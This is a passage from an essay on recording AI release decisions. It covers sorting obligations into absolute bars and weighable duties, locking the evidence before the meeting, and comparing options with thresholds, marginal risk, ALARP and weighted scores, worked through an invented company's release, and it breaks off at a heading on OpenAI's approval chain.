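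Take again the developer that wants to store prompts for 30 days to detect misuse, and suppose that it is a large developer in California whose customers include hospitals. Its list might begin like this:

| Obligation | Source | Mark | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report by the release date | SB 53 | Bar | The legislature |
| Store no prompts from hospitals | Signed contracts | Bar | The developer and each hospital, jointly |
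| Make reasonable efforts to detect misuse across sessions | The developer's published framework | Weighable | The developer's board |
| Give security teams strong defensive tools | A principle on the developer's website | Weighable | The chief executive |

Sorting the obligations comes before comparing the options because a good overall score can hide a breach. Storing everyone's prompts might score highest overall because of its detection, cost and speed, even though it would break the developer's contracts with the hospitals. Marking the contracts as a bar removes that option before anyone adds up the scores. Sorting first also helps because a team that already has a favourite option has a motive to call any conflicting obligation flexible.

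Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) makes a similar division, though it covers the conduct of the company's models, not its release decisions. Most of it concerns factors that Claude should weigh, but it also includes some hard constraints, which are things Claude should never do.

The opposite danger is that every department records its own duty as a bar, ruling out any option that conflicts with it, until no options are left and exceptions become routine. A sensible safeguard is to require anyone who records a bar to quote the wording that creates it and name who could change that wording.

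### When two bars collide

Some conflicts between obligations can be settled by legal ranking rules, under which a higher law prevails over a lower one, a later law over an earlier one, and a specific law over a general one. Alexy (2003) notes in *Balancing and Subsumption* that such rules can often resolve a conflict without any balancing. For example, a statute that requires a company to keep certain records overrides the company's own deletion policy, so the entry needs only the statute and the ranking rule. The rules help less with promises, because a company can't cancel a commitment to its customers by making a newer one to the public.

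Most safety obligations forbid something, so an organisation can usually satisfy all of them by not releasing. If the deciders merely dislike that option, they are weighing a safety obligation against a launch date. Two obligations normally conflict only when at least one of them requires the organisation to act. Suppose the hospitals already use the model, under contracts that oblige the developer to keep it running and to store nothing. New tests then put the model over a threshold at which the developer's framework forbids operating it without stored logs. The developer would breach the contracts by switching the model off or storing logs, and would breach the framework by running it without them.

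The developer can look for another option, such as keeping the logs on the hospitals' own servers, if the framework allows that. Otherwise one of the rules has to change. The hospitals might agree to new terms, or the developer might amend its framework, subject to SB 53's rules on publishing changes. The record then needs to include the old wording, the new wording, the reason, the date and the name of whoever had the authority to make the change. If both prohibitions are statutory, the developer can change neither and has to go to a regulator or a court.

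Presenting the setting aside of an absolute bar as ordinary weighing would be misleading. A duty that can be weighed against others still applies after it is outweighed in one case, but a bar that can be outweighed was never absolute, and a later reader has reason to doubt the other bars on the list. The people at a release meeting may also lack the authority to amend a contract or a framework, however good their judgment of risk. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule of June 2026 took the right form because it was a general change of terms with its own text and starting date.

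### At least three real options

An option is real if someone could carry it out and the organisation could live with the result. Each one needs an owner, an earliest date and a rough cost. The developer in the example has at least four:

- **A:** release to everyone and store all prompts for 30 days;
- **B:** release to everyone, store nothing, and screen requests one at a time;
- **C:** release now to customers who accept storage, and later to the hospitals;
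- **D:** delay the release until monitoring software can run on customers' own servers.

Option A would breach the hospital contracts, so it is ruled out unless the hospitals agree to amend them. It should still be listed, with the reason it was ruled out. Option D needs a condition for revisiting it, such as a successful trial of the software or a fixed date.

Requiring at least three options makes it harder to set the preferred release against an obviously bad alternative, although a team could still add two bad ones. Software architects interviewed for *An Empirical Study on Collaborative Architecture Decision Making in Software Teams* (2017) described groupthink, which can keep a group from considering every alternative or evaluating the risks. Some experimental evidence also supports writing the alternatives down. In an experiment described in *Applying empirical software engineering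 to software architecture* (2017), individuals and teams made design decisions more effectively after requirements changed when they had documentation of the goals and alternatives than when they had no rationale. The experiment concerned a software prototype, but a change in requirements is much like the occurrence of a revisit condition.

### Evidence, uncertainty and supplier

The record should give each piece of evidence an identifier and state its date, the model version tested, the result and its uncertainty. It should also name whoever produced the evidence and state any interest they have in the outcome. A product team's result may be as accurate as an outside laboratory's, but readers should be able to tell them apart.

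When testers try to extract forbidden help from a model and never succeed, the entry should state how many attempts they made, because that number affects how much uncertainty remains. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level. That rate is about 9.5% after 30 failed attempts and about 1% after 300. These figures apply to real attacks only if the testers attacked the way real attackers would, so the entry should also describe their methods and how much time they had.

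Some evidence will be missing. In the example, the developer may not know how many hospitals would accept storage. The entry should then state that nobody has asked them and give the assumption the team used instead. Predictions are also worth writing down because people can later compare them with what happened in use, as *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, 1991) points out. "We expect fewer than 20 false alerts a week" is more useful for this than "the false-alert rate is acceptable".

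### Locking the entry before the meeting

US courts review a government agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. As Brandes recounts, the Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that an agency may later elaborate on its original reasons but may not supply new ones. The rule doesn't bind private companies, but its rationale still applies to them, because readers can't tell an accurate account written after the decision from a rationalisation.

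Brandes therefore wants the deciding authority to make the record when it issues the decision, and proposes an automatic check that by default flags any record created more than 24 hours later. Even the same evening is rather late to record options and evidence, because everyone then knows which option was chosen, and it is tempting to leave out a close competitor or an awkward test result. If the first half of the record is locked before the meeting, nobody can remove them afterwards. No study cited here has tested whether this leads to better decisions, and Brandes does not claim that the paper's own format does.

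The writer can lock the first half by saving a dated, read-only copy and sending it to someone outside the release team, because a writer who held the only copy could alter its timestamp. If new evidence turns up during the meeting, the writer adds it under its own date without changing the original text. The rationale, any dissent and the signatures go in the second half, which stays open.

### What the older design methods contribute

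The issue-based information system (IBIS), which Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel devised in 1970, is the oldest of the methods behind this procedure. As Fischer and colleagues explain it, an issue is a question under discussion, a position is a proposed answer, an argument is a reason for or against a position, and the resolution is the choice of which positions to accept and reject. For a release, the issue might be how to offer the model to hospitals, and options A to D would be the positions. The procedure takes from IBIS the practice of keeping rejected answers together with the arguments for them.

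However, it treated each issue as separate, even though the answer to one question often depends on the answer to another. Raymond McCall's later version, known as PHI, linked each question to the ones it affected. A release record needs the same links. For example, option D is only worth considering if the customers can run the software, so the team should find that out first.

*Questions, Options, and Criteria* (MacLean, Young and colleagues, 1991) added explicit criteria for assessing and comparing the options. This discourages a team from praising one option for its privacy and another for its speed without checking both options against both criteria. In a release record, most of the criteria come from the list of obligations. MacLean and colleagues did not intend the method to record the design process, which limits its use for checking a decision later. Designers construct the analysis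 alongside the product, so they can keep tidying it as their ideas change. A release record therefore also needs to be dated and locked against later edits.

The architecture decision record is the most widely used of these formats today. Software architect Michael Nygard proposed it in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011) as a text of one or two pages with a title and four main fields:

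- **Context:** the competing pressures on the decision, in neutral language;
- **Decision:** what the team will do, in full sentences;
- **Status:** proposed, accepted, deprecated or superseded;
- **Consequences:** all the expected results, including the bad ones.

Teams number the records in sequence and keep the old ones after reversing a decision. A release record can reuse nearly all of this. Its locked first half is an expanded context field with the status "proposed". Nygard's template has no separate field for rejected options, so a team that follows it exactly may well omit them.

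Brandes finds a broader gap in all three formats, which have no place to record the authority or rule that settled the matter, the scope of the resulting approval, what the approval doesn't establish, or how to challenge it. A software team can do without these details when it is free to revisit its own choice, but a release affects customers and the public, who can't reopen the decision themselves.

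### Why engineers stop keeping records

IBIS had good funding and prominent users. Between 1970 and 1980 it was used in projects for the United Nations, the West German parliament and several other public bodies, but according to Fischer and colleagues none got past the pilot stage. PHI did somewhat better. In 1985 McCall asked two design classes of about 20 students each to record their reasoning while they designed a shopping centre. They did so until they began to draw the buildings in detail, when it became practically impossible to get them to keep recording.

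The main reason is that the writer does the work and someone else benefits. *Design Rationale*, a 2006 review by Horner and Atwood, takes this point from Jonathan Grudin's research on software for groups. One exception among PHI's users supports it. A physician hired to test the system full-time wrote the equivalent of 500 single-spaced pages on health policy in 11 weeks, but in that case the document was the product. Users who had something else to design found that the effort outweighed the immediate benefit.

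Later work on software also suggests that developers rarely record detailed rationale. Hooey (2007) attributes this to the time it takes. *One Size Fits All?* (Nogueira, Silva and Conte, 2026) cites a survey of 2,000 open-source projects in which developers rarely recorded their reasons because documentation conflicted with fast-moving development. *Context Matters* (2026) reports on a study of more than 900 GitHub repositories with architecture decision records. About half of these repositories had fewer than five records. Teams may have given up after a trial, although some projects may have had few big decisions to make.

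People also leave things out on purpose. Horner and Atwood mention designers who fear that others will use their reasoning against them, and colleagues who disagree but stay silent to avoid a confrontation. *Accountability Capture* (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 23 said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping, and 16 said their organisation had to record information it would rather not. But 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the change positive. These are self-reports from an online panel about many kinds of records. The fear of having one's reasoning used against one is probably stronger in a release decision, where a regulator or a court may read the file.

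Records of design reasoning don't always help readers much. Horner and Atwood cite an evaluation in which design documents answered only 41% of the questions people asked about the reasons for a design. *Design rationale* (2008) noted that after more than 30 years of research it was still unclear whether recording these reasons was worthwhile. However, Nogueira and colleagues summarise an industrial case study in which architecture decision records improved team satisfaction and reduced reliance on individual memory.

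The most promising remedy is to make the record immediately useful to its writer. A release meeting needs a briefing paper anyway, so using the locked entry as that paper adds fairly little work. The entry's length also matters. *Architecture Decision Record*, a guide on Martin Fowler's software website, recommends a single page with links to supporting material. Nogueira and colleagues had 33 students compare Nygard's short template with a more structured one called MADR, and Nygard's scored higher overall. The scoring put most weight on ease of use and willingness to recommend the template, so we can't conclude from it which template would better help a reader reconstruct a disputed decision years later. A short main entry with the evidence in linked files is a reasonable compromise.

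Language models can do some of the writing. *GADR* (2026) investigates using several models together to draft decision records from meeting transcripts, partly because a single model can be less accurate on long, noisy conversations. Transcripts of preparatory meetings might help with the first half of a release record, but they won't include options or objections that nobody raised.

### Amazon's matrix of competing criteria

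The matrix that AWS recommends can serve as a template for part of this work, with a limit for each competing criterion. The conflicts in this table are AWS's own examples, while the limits and justifications are invented to show how a team might fill it in:

| Competing criteria | Conflict | Limits | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and explainability | Stricter privacy may restrict what the team can explain about the model | No personal data in explanations; a general reason for every refusal | Users can act on a general reason, but nobody can undo a leak |
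| Accuracy and latency | A higher accuracy target may slow the responses | At least 93% correct; a response within 3 seconds | A wrong answer costs users more than a short wait |
| Privacy and accuracy | Stronger privacy may reduce accuracy | No customer records in training; accuracy may fall to 93% | The product remains useful at 93% |

The matrix is quick to fill in and makes conflicts hard to overlook. It also has a column for limits, which Nygard's template lacks. Its biggest omission is the absolute bar, because AWS's advice to reconsider thresholds makes no exception for those set by law or contract. A team could lower a legal minimum in the matrix as easily as a response-time target.

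The matrix also compares criteria rather than options, so it leaves out delay and restricted access. AWS's instructions don't require a record of who supplied the evidence, when the team set the limits, or who signed. Because safety criteria and performance targets share a table, a reader can't readily see when the team put speed ahead of safety.

Some of this reflects the guidance's purpose. It is part of AWS's *Responsible AI Lens* (2025), which is for teams building a product for a specific use. AWS says the Lens does not cover the design of general-purpose systems such as foundation models. AWS also describes the contents as considerations, not requirements, and warns against using them as a compliance checklist. A team that already uses the matrix can adapt it by adding columns for the source of each limit, whether it is a bar, the evidence and who supplied it, and the date. The options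 need a separate table, with a row for each option and a column for each obligation.

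## Weighing the duties and showing the calculation

Once a team has locked its options and evidence, the decision-makers have to compare the options. Four methods are common: fixed thresholds, marginal risk, the rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, and benefit-risk tables or weighted scores. These methods can favour different options on the same evidence, so the record has to include the method used and enough of the working for a reader to redo the comparison.

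### An invented release

The following company and all its figures are invented. The company runs a chat model that causes 40 serious incidents a week, mostly through dangerously wrong advice. The replacement causes only 10, but it is also more useful to criminals, so misuse adds some more. The company compares three options over 12 weeks:

- **A:** full release now, with 5 misuse incidents a week;
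- **B:** restricted release now, with 2 misuse incidents a week. All 2 million users move to the new model, but it refuses some high-risk tasks, and the company keeps their messages for 30 days to detect misuse;
- **C:** a six-week delay, then release with better safeguards and no stored messages, with 1 misuse incident a week after release.

| Option | Weeks 1 to 6 | Weeks 7 to 12 | Total incidents |
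|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 × (10 + 5) = 90 | 6 × (10 + 5) = 90 | 180 |
| B | 6 × (10 + 2) = 72 | 6 × (10 + 2) = 72 | 144 |
| C | 6 × 40 = 240 | 6 × (10 + 1) = 66 | 306 |

Option B has the lowest total. Delay does worst, although it sounds cautious, because people keep using the old model for six weeks. A team can easily miss those 240 incidents if it counts only the new model's harm, so the record should show what happens during a delay as well as after it.

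The table leaves out the loss of privacy under option B, which has no obvious equivalent in incidents.

### Fixed thresholds

A fixed threshold is a limit the organisation sets before it sees the results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for managing severe risks, sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for each of biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Before release, a model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI decides in advance which automated test scores suggest that a model may have reached a level.

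Because the capability limit is fixed, nobody can quietly move it after a disappointing test. But the decision still requires a lot of judgment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's leaders, considers all the available evidence as well as the scores. The framework also doesn't put a number on "sufficiently minimize", so the residual risk OpenAI will accept isn't fixed.

The result may also be inconclusive, and a form with only "crossed" and "not crossed" has no correct entry for that case. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it was still developing. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company called this a preliminary assessment but had already paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.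 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September, after more tests.

The record should give the threshold's exact wording on the day of the decision, the measured result, the distance between the two, and the name of whoever judged an unclear case. Thresholds change, so someone who reads "not crossed" a year later needs to know which version was used. Anthropic, for example, clarified its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and revised it in July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says in its changelog that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

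A pass-or-fail sheet can hide the harm caused by the limit itself. Suppose the invented company had set a limit of 3 misuse incidents a week. Options B and C would both pass, and the limit would give no reason to prefer either. With a limit of 1.5, only C would pass, and the company would accept 162 more incidents than under B, which the sheet wouldn't show. OpenAI's thresholds couldn't separate the options either, because its framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

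A threshold with burdensome consequences also gives the developer a reason not to find that a model has crossed it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Recording the raw scores next to the verdict lets a later reader check whether they support the verdict, though it won't remove the incentive.

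### Marginal risk

The risk that a release adds has to be measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the answer. Suppose four out of five people who misuse the invented company's model would otherwise have done the same thing with a rival's. Then only a fifth of the misuse is added by the release. Option A's 60 misuse incidents over the 12 weeks become 12, and option B's 24 become about 5. B's advantage over A falls from 36 incidents to about 7, which makes storing the messages of 2 million people much harder to defend.

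Developers use different baselines, sometimes within one document. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's newer model can't lower the score. Anthropic also gives a fixed baseline, the best AI models of 2023, as an example for one of its weapons thresholds. But when OpenAI's advisory group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it also considers the baseline risk from other developers' models, which rises whenever a rival releases a dangerous model.

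Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its requirements because of a rival. It applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm this. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it meets three conditions:

1. It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
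2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this claim.

One objection is that rivals can use such clauses to lower each other's standards. If one company relaxes its safeguards, a second can cite it to justify doing the same, and a third can cite the second. OpenAI included the third condition to avoid this "race to the bottom".

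That reply only partly works. Suppose three developers' safeguards each stop 99% of attacks, and a fourth developer releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60%. If all three have OpenAI's clause, none of them may drop to 60% or below, so they can't push each other below the weakest developer's level. But the third condition alone would let all of them drop to 61%. The first condition has to prevent that, but each developer assesses for itself whether its own adjustment adds meaningful risk, and three adjustments that each look negligible may add meaningful risk together.

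Rivals' models can also affect a decision when no one invokes section 4.3, through the baseline risk that the advisory group considers in its ordinary review. The three conditions don't apply in that review, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments. A record should therefore state whether other developers' models influenced the decision, and under which provision. It should also quote the provision, since Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

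Anthropic has more detailed rules on what to write down. If the company finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, its Risk Report must cover four additional matters:

- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors';
- how the comparison affected the risk assessment;
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its models available or advancing them;
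- what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. This is the most useful of its rules for anyone designing a form. In the invented case, both figures would appear for option A: 60 misuse incidents, of which the company estimates that 12 are marginal. A reader who rejects the assumption about rivals can then go back to 60. (Anthropic requires higher approval when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision.)

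These clauses tend to become broader. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this if any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They point out that a company relying on such a clause has an incentive to argue that its marginal risk is small even when it isn't. They still preferred the 2026 policy because they thought open reasoning was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, but they worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

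Comparison with competitors can also raise standards. Anthropic's policy requires it to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is significantly better and Anthropic could implement it at a similar or lower cost. A form that covers competitors should therefore include their better safeguards as well as their worse ones.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law often requires an organisation to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The definition comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, quotes the judgment. Under that judgment, the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out the measure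 only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

This differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis because the balance starts out tilted towards safety. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft from an association of pipeline operators that summarises HSE's view, expresses the test as a formula. A measure is not worth doing if

costs ÷ benefits > 1 × DF,

where DF is the disproportion factor. The factor varies upwards from 1 according to the circumstances.

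In the invented case, suppose the restrictions and message storage in option B cost the company £900,000 over 12 weeks and prevent 36 incidents compared with A. If the company values preventing one incident at £10,000, the benefit is £360,000 and the ratio of cost to benefit is 2.5. The measures would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The company would have to adopt them under a disproportion factor of 3 but could refuse under a factor of 2.

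According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an organisation should subtract its own gains from the cost of a measure. If the stored messages saved the company £200,000 in debugging, the net cost would be £700,000 and the ratio about 1.9. The company would then have to adopt the measures even with a factor of 2. The record therefore needs the gross cost, the savings, the value placed on each incident, the factor, and the date the team chose the factor, so that a reader can see if the team chose 2 after calculating 2.5.

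AI developers can estimate some of these costs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the cost of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute overhead. That is a large sum for a company of OpenAI's size, but it isn't necessarily disproportionate. The test also requires an estimate of what the monitoring prevents.

ALARP works best when a safety obligation conflicts with money or speed, and is much less helpful when two safety obligations conflict. Option B mainly sacrifices users' privacy, so the users bear the loss, whereas the mine owner in *Edwards* was weighing his own expense. A privacy officer could also apply the test in reverse and ask whether the extra misuse under A is grossly disproportionate to the privacy that A protects. Each duty would then have a presumption in its favour, and the two would cancel out.

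The legal authority for the test is also less secure than its long use suggests. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance on the meaning of ALARP. SHP's *legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in a British safety magazine, notes that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the main modern statute, the Health and Safety at Work Act. SHP has also reported that Lord Mance criticized the gross disproportion test in a later appeal, *Baker*. Practitioners still use the method, and UKOPA published a second edition of *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* in January 2026. An AI company that adopts the test voluntarily should describe it as a policy choice and not imply that the law on chat models requires it.

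### Benefit-risk tables and weighted scores

A benefit-risk table has a row for each effect and a column for each option, and it keeps every effect in its own unit:

| Effect over 12 weeks | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary incidents | 120 | 120 | 300 |
| Misuse incidents | 60 | 24 | 6 |
| People whose messages the company stores | 0 | 2 million | 0 |

The table has no total, so the decision-makers still have to explain in words why they preferred one column. A real table would also need a range and a source for each estimate. Even this short version is more informative than the earlier totals, because it shows that B and C differ in the kind of harm as well as the amount.

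Weighted scoring produces a total. The team converts each row to a scale, usually with 100 for the best option and 0 for the worst, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the weights are 50% for ordinary incidents, 30% for misuse and 20% for privacy:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary incidents | 50% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Misuse | 30% | 0 | 67 | 100 |
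| Privacy | 20% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Weighted total | | 70 | 70 | 50 |

Options A and B tie. If the team moves five percentage points of weight from misuse to privacy, A wins by 75 to 67. If it moves five points the other way, B wins by 73 to 65. The result therefore depends on whether privacy deserves 15% or 25%, which few people could say confidently.

Scores on these scales also depend on which options are being compared. If the team drops option C, which came last, B becomes the best remaining option on misuse and its score on that row rises from 67 to 100. With the original weights, B now beats A by 80 to 70, even though neither option has changed. A team that wanted B could get it by deleting C, which is another reason to lock the options before the meeting.

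A record that uses weighted scores should include the raw figures, the rule for converting them to scores, the weights, and who set the weights and when. It should also show the range of weights for which the chosen option still scores highest. Scores are convenient for shortening a list of 20 options, but for a choice between three, the plain table is usually better because the argument over weights takes longer to follow than the facts.

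### What would reverse the choice

The decision-makers in the invented case prefer B to C because B leads to 162 fewer incidents. They can check how much this preference depends on the estimates by calculating how wrong each estimate would have to be to change it.

Let *m* be the number of misuse incidents a week under option B. B's total is then 12 × (10 + *m*), which equals C's total of 306 when *m* is 15.5. Misuse would have to be nearly eight times the estimate of 2 before C became the better choice.

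The sum also treats all incidents as equally bad. Misuse may well do more damage, because criminals choose their targets. Let *w* be the number of ordinary incidents that one misuse incident counts for. B has 120 ordinary incidents and 24 misuse incidents, and C has 300 and 6, so the two options tie when

120 + 24*w* = 300 + 6*w*,

which gives *w* = 10. If one misuse incident counts for more than 10 ordinary ones, C is better.

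Testing the estimates separately makes B look safer than it is, since both could be wrong at once. With both in the same equation, 120 + 12*mw* = 300 + 6*w*, the tie occurs at *m* = 0.5 + 15/*w*:

| One misuse incident counts for | C becomes better above |
|---|---|
| 1 ordinary incident | 15.5 misuse incidents a week |
| 3 ordinary incidents | 5.5 a week |
| 5 ordinary incidents | 3.5 a week |
| 10 ordinary incidents | 2 a week |

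Someone who thinks misuse is five times as bad should be uneasy about B, because an actual rate of 4 a week would reverse the choice.

Less visible assumptions should be checked the same way. The company assumed that everyone would move to the new model under B. If the restrictions annoyed some people enough to keep them on the old model, they would keep having incidents at the old rate. With misuse still at 2 a week, C would be better than B if more than 45% of use stayed on the old model. The 12-week period matters less, because after week 12 C has only one fewer incident a week than B and would need another 162 weeks to catch up.

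### Why the central estimate misleads

Suppose the company's testers consider anything from 0.5 to 20 misuse incidents a week plausible under option B. B's total could then be anywhere from 126 to 360, a range that includes C's total of 306. A record with only the central figures, 144 for B and 306 for C, would make a fairly uncertain choice look easy.

A range doesn't show how likely its extremes are, so the testers should add those probabilities if they can. If every value between 0.5 and 20 were equally likely, there would be about a 23% chance of misuse exceeding 15.5 a week. The average would be 10.25 a week, which gives B a total of 243. B would still be better on average, but the company would be accepting that 23% chance of having made the worse choice. Deciders would disagree about whether to accept that risk, and they can't discuss it if the record shows only 144.

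The testers should also ask whether an error in B's misuse estimate implies one in C's. The calculation so far varies B's misuse but holds C's at 1 incident a week. If the testers have underestimated the attackers, they have probably done so for both options. Suppose C's safeguards always halve B's misuse. When B has 20 misuse incidents a week, C has 10 after its release, and both options total 360. Under this assumption, B is at least as good as C across the whole range. The assumption matters more than the exact central estimate, so the record should state whether the team treated the two errors as linked.

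### From a reversal point to a revisit condition

The company can also turn the figure of 15.5 into a revisit condition, because it can measure misuse after release. A usable condition needs a measured quantity, a limit, a period, a person who has to act and a deadline. "We will keep misuse under review" wouldn't be good enough, because nobody could show whether it had happened.

The limit on the dashboard should usually be lower than the reversal point, because monitoring misses things. If the company thinks its monitors catch half of all misuse, a true rate of 15.5 would appear as fewer than 8 a week. Weekly counts also vary by chance, so a two-week period is safer than one. The entry might read:

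> If the monitoring team confirms more than 14 misuse incidents in any two consecutive weeks, the head of safety must reconvene the deciders within three working days. The company will accept no new users until they have met.

If incidents occur at the expected rate of two a week and the monitors catch half of them, the monitors would find about two a fortnight, so a false alarm is very unlikely. The record should include the assumed catch rate, since a better estimate would change the limit.

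Crossing the limit means the original reason for preferring B to C may no longer hold, but it doesn't necessarily mean the company should withdraw the new model. Going back to the old one would mean 40 incidents a week, which is worse than B unless misuse exceeds 30. If the better safeguards are almost ready when the limit is crossed, the company should probably keep B running and add them early. A revisit condition should therefore reopen the decision without dictating the outcome. The company might still want an automatic stop at a much higher figure, such as 30, where waiting three days for a meeting would be hard to justify.

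The company can build the better safeguards in six weeks while B is running. If it adds them after week 6, the total falls to 72 + 66 = 138, below all three original options. The safeguards also work without stored messages, so the company may be able to stop storing messages. The record should therefore contain a second condition, based on a date rather than a measurement, that reopens the decision at the end of week 6 and includes an explicit question about whether storage is still necessary. Otherwise temporary storage could easily become permanent because nobody had a reason to raise the question.

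OpenAI's framework has a looser version. If the company finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it will validate the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. That suits a general policy covering many models. The record for a particular release can be more exact, because by then the company has the estimates it needs to calculate a limit.

### Duties without a common unit

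The 144 incidents under B rightly exclude privacy. The record should still list privacy next to the total, as a separate entry in its own units, because omitting it would treat its value as zero.

"Two million users, 30 days" is a start, but the seriousness of the loss also depends on how the data is held and who can read it. The same number of stored messages is a much smaller intrusion if only software can read them. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), when Anthropic was designing a system for storing monitoring data on customers' own servers, a group of bank security chiefs asked who holds the data, who holds the encryption keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look. The invented company could usefully ask the same questions.

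The stated period needs checking too. Under its retention rule, Anthropic automatically deletes messages after 30 days, except those its safety systems have flagged and those it has a legal duty to keep. An honest entry would estimate how many people fall under the exceptions and explain why the period is 30 days. Help Net Security observed that Anthropic had not claimed detection required exactly 30 days. If Anthropic could catch nearly as much misuse by keeping messages for seven days, it could reduce the privacy loss without giving up much safety.

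Next, the deciders should write down the exchange that their choice implies. Compared with A, option B prevents 36 incidents and requires the company to store the messages of 2 million people, or about 56,000 people for each incident prevented. Compared with C, B prevents 162 incidents, or one for about every 12,000 people. The deciders only have to state that they found the exchange acceptable and why, not that these rates are correct. Many people would agree with them if most of the 36 incidents were life-threatening, but fewer would if most were minor frauds.

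Some organisations would go further and convert privacy into incidents or money, and there is a good case for this. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends that departments make more use of evidence-based values for preventing deaths and other harms, to make their decisions more consistent and transparent. Without a common value, one department might spend heavily to prevent a single death while another refuses a cheap measure that would prevent several. People who decline to price something still make choices that imply a price, which may vary widely between meetings. Critics can at least challenge a published figure. Including an effect in the sum also helps protect interests that get less attention, because people easily forget what was left out once they have seen the total.

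The first objection is that the number would be unreliable. British safety analysts have an established value for preventing a fatality, and UKOPA updated the one in its guide this year. AI developers have no comparable figure for 30 days of a stranger's messages, so a company with an interest in the result would have to invent one. The break-even rate against A is 56,000 people per incident, so a staff member who prefers B only has to propose 60,000. The calculation would look objective even though the assumed rate had determined the outcome.

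A single total in money also hides who gains and who loses. The people whose messages the company stores are mostly not the people criminals would have harmed, and may not have agreed to help those people. A common unit also makes every duty look tradeable, even an absolute prohibition such as one in a hospital's contract.

For most releases, it is better to add up harms of the same kind, such as incidents, and to record privacy separately, along with the implied exchange rate between the two. Anthropic's policy similarly requires its Risk Reports to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and why, but doesn't require a common unit. A purely verbal explanation is hard to compare with the previous one, and writing down the implied exchange rate every time partly fixes this. If the invented company's next release stores the messages of 500,000 people to prevent two incidents, the rate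 will have risen from 56,000 people per incident to 250,000, and the decision-makers should have to explain why they now accept a much greater loss of privacy for each incident prevented.

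## Who signs, and what the signature accepts

Suppose the invented company chooses option B, the restricted release with 30 days of stored messages. It estimates that there will still be 144 serious incidents in 12 weeks and that 2 million people will lose some privacy. Somebody has to accept this on the company's behalf. Many approval forms record this as one line marked "approved" above several signatures. A year later, nobody can tell whether the head of testing supported the release or only vouched for her results.

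### Four acts behind one signature

A clearer form has a separate line for each of the four things people do when they sign:

| Act | Who might sign | What the person states |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the evidence | Head of testing | These results are accurate for this model version, with the limits listed |
| Advising | Safety committee | We recommend option B, for these reasons |
| Accepting residual risk | Chief executive | I choose option B and accept the incidents and the stored messages |
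| Overseeing | Board committee | We reviewed the decision and let it stand, or sent it back |

Someone can honestly confirm the evidence and still think the release is a mistake. The limits of the evidence matter as much as the results. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its capability tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as giving it many attempts at a task. Its internal Capability Report disclosed the gap, so anyone who relied on the report could allow for it.

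The person who accepts the risk must be able to refuse it. If a product manager has no power to delay the launch, her signature shows only that she was told about the risk.

Overseers tend to leave no record when they don't act. In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who controls frontier AI, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that AI laboratories have independent supervisors who record their decisions not to act. Their example is FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. A board committee that reads a decision and lets it stand should therefore sign and date a record of its choice not to intervene.

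### OpenAI's approval chain

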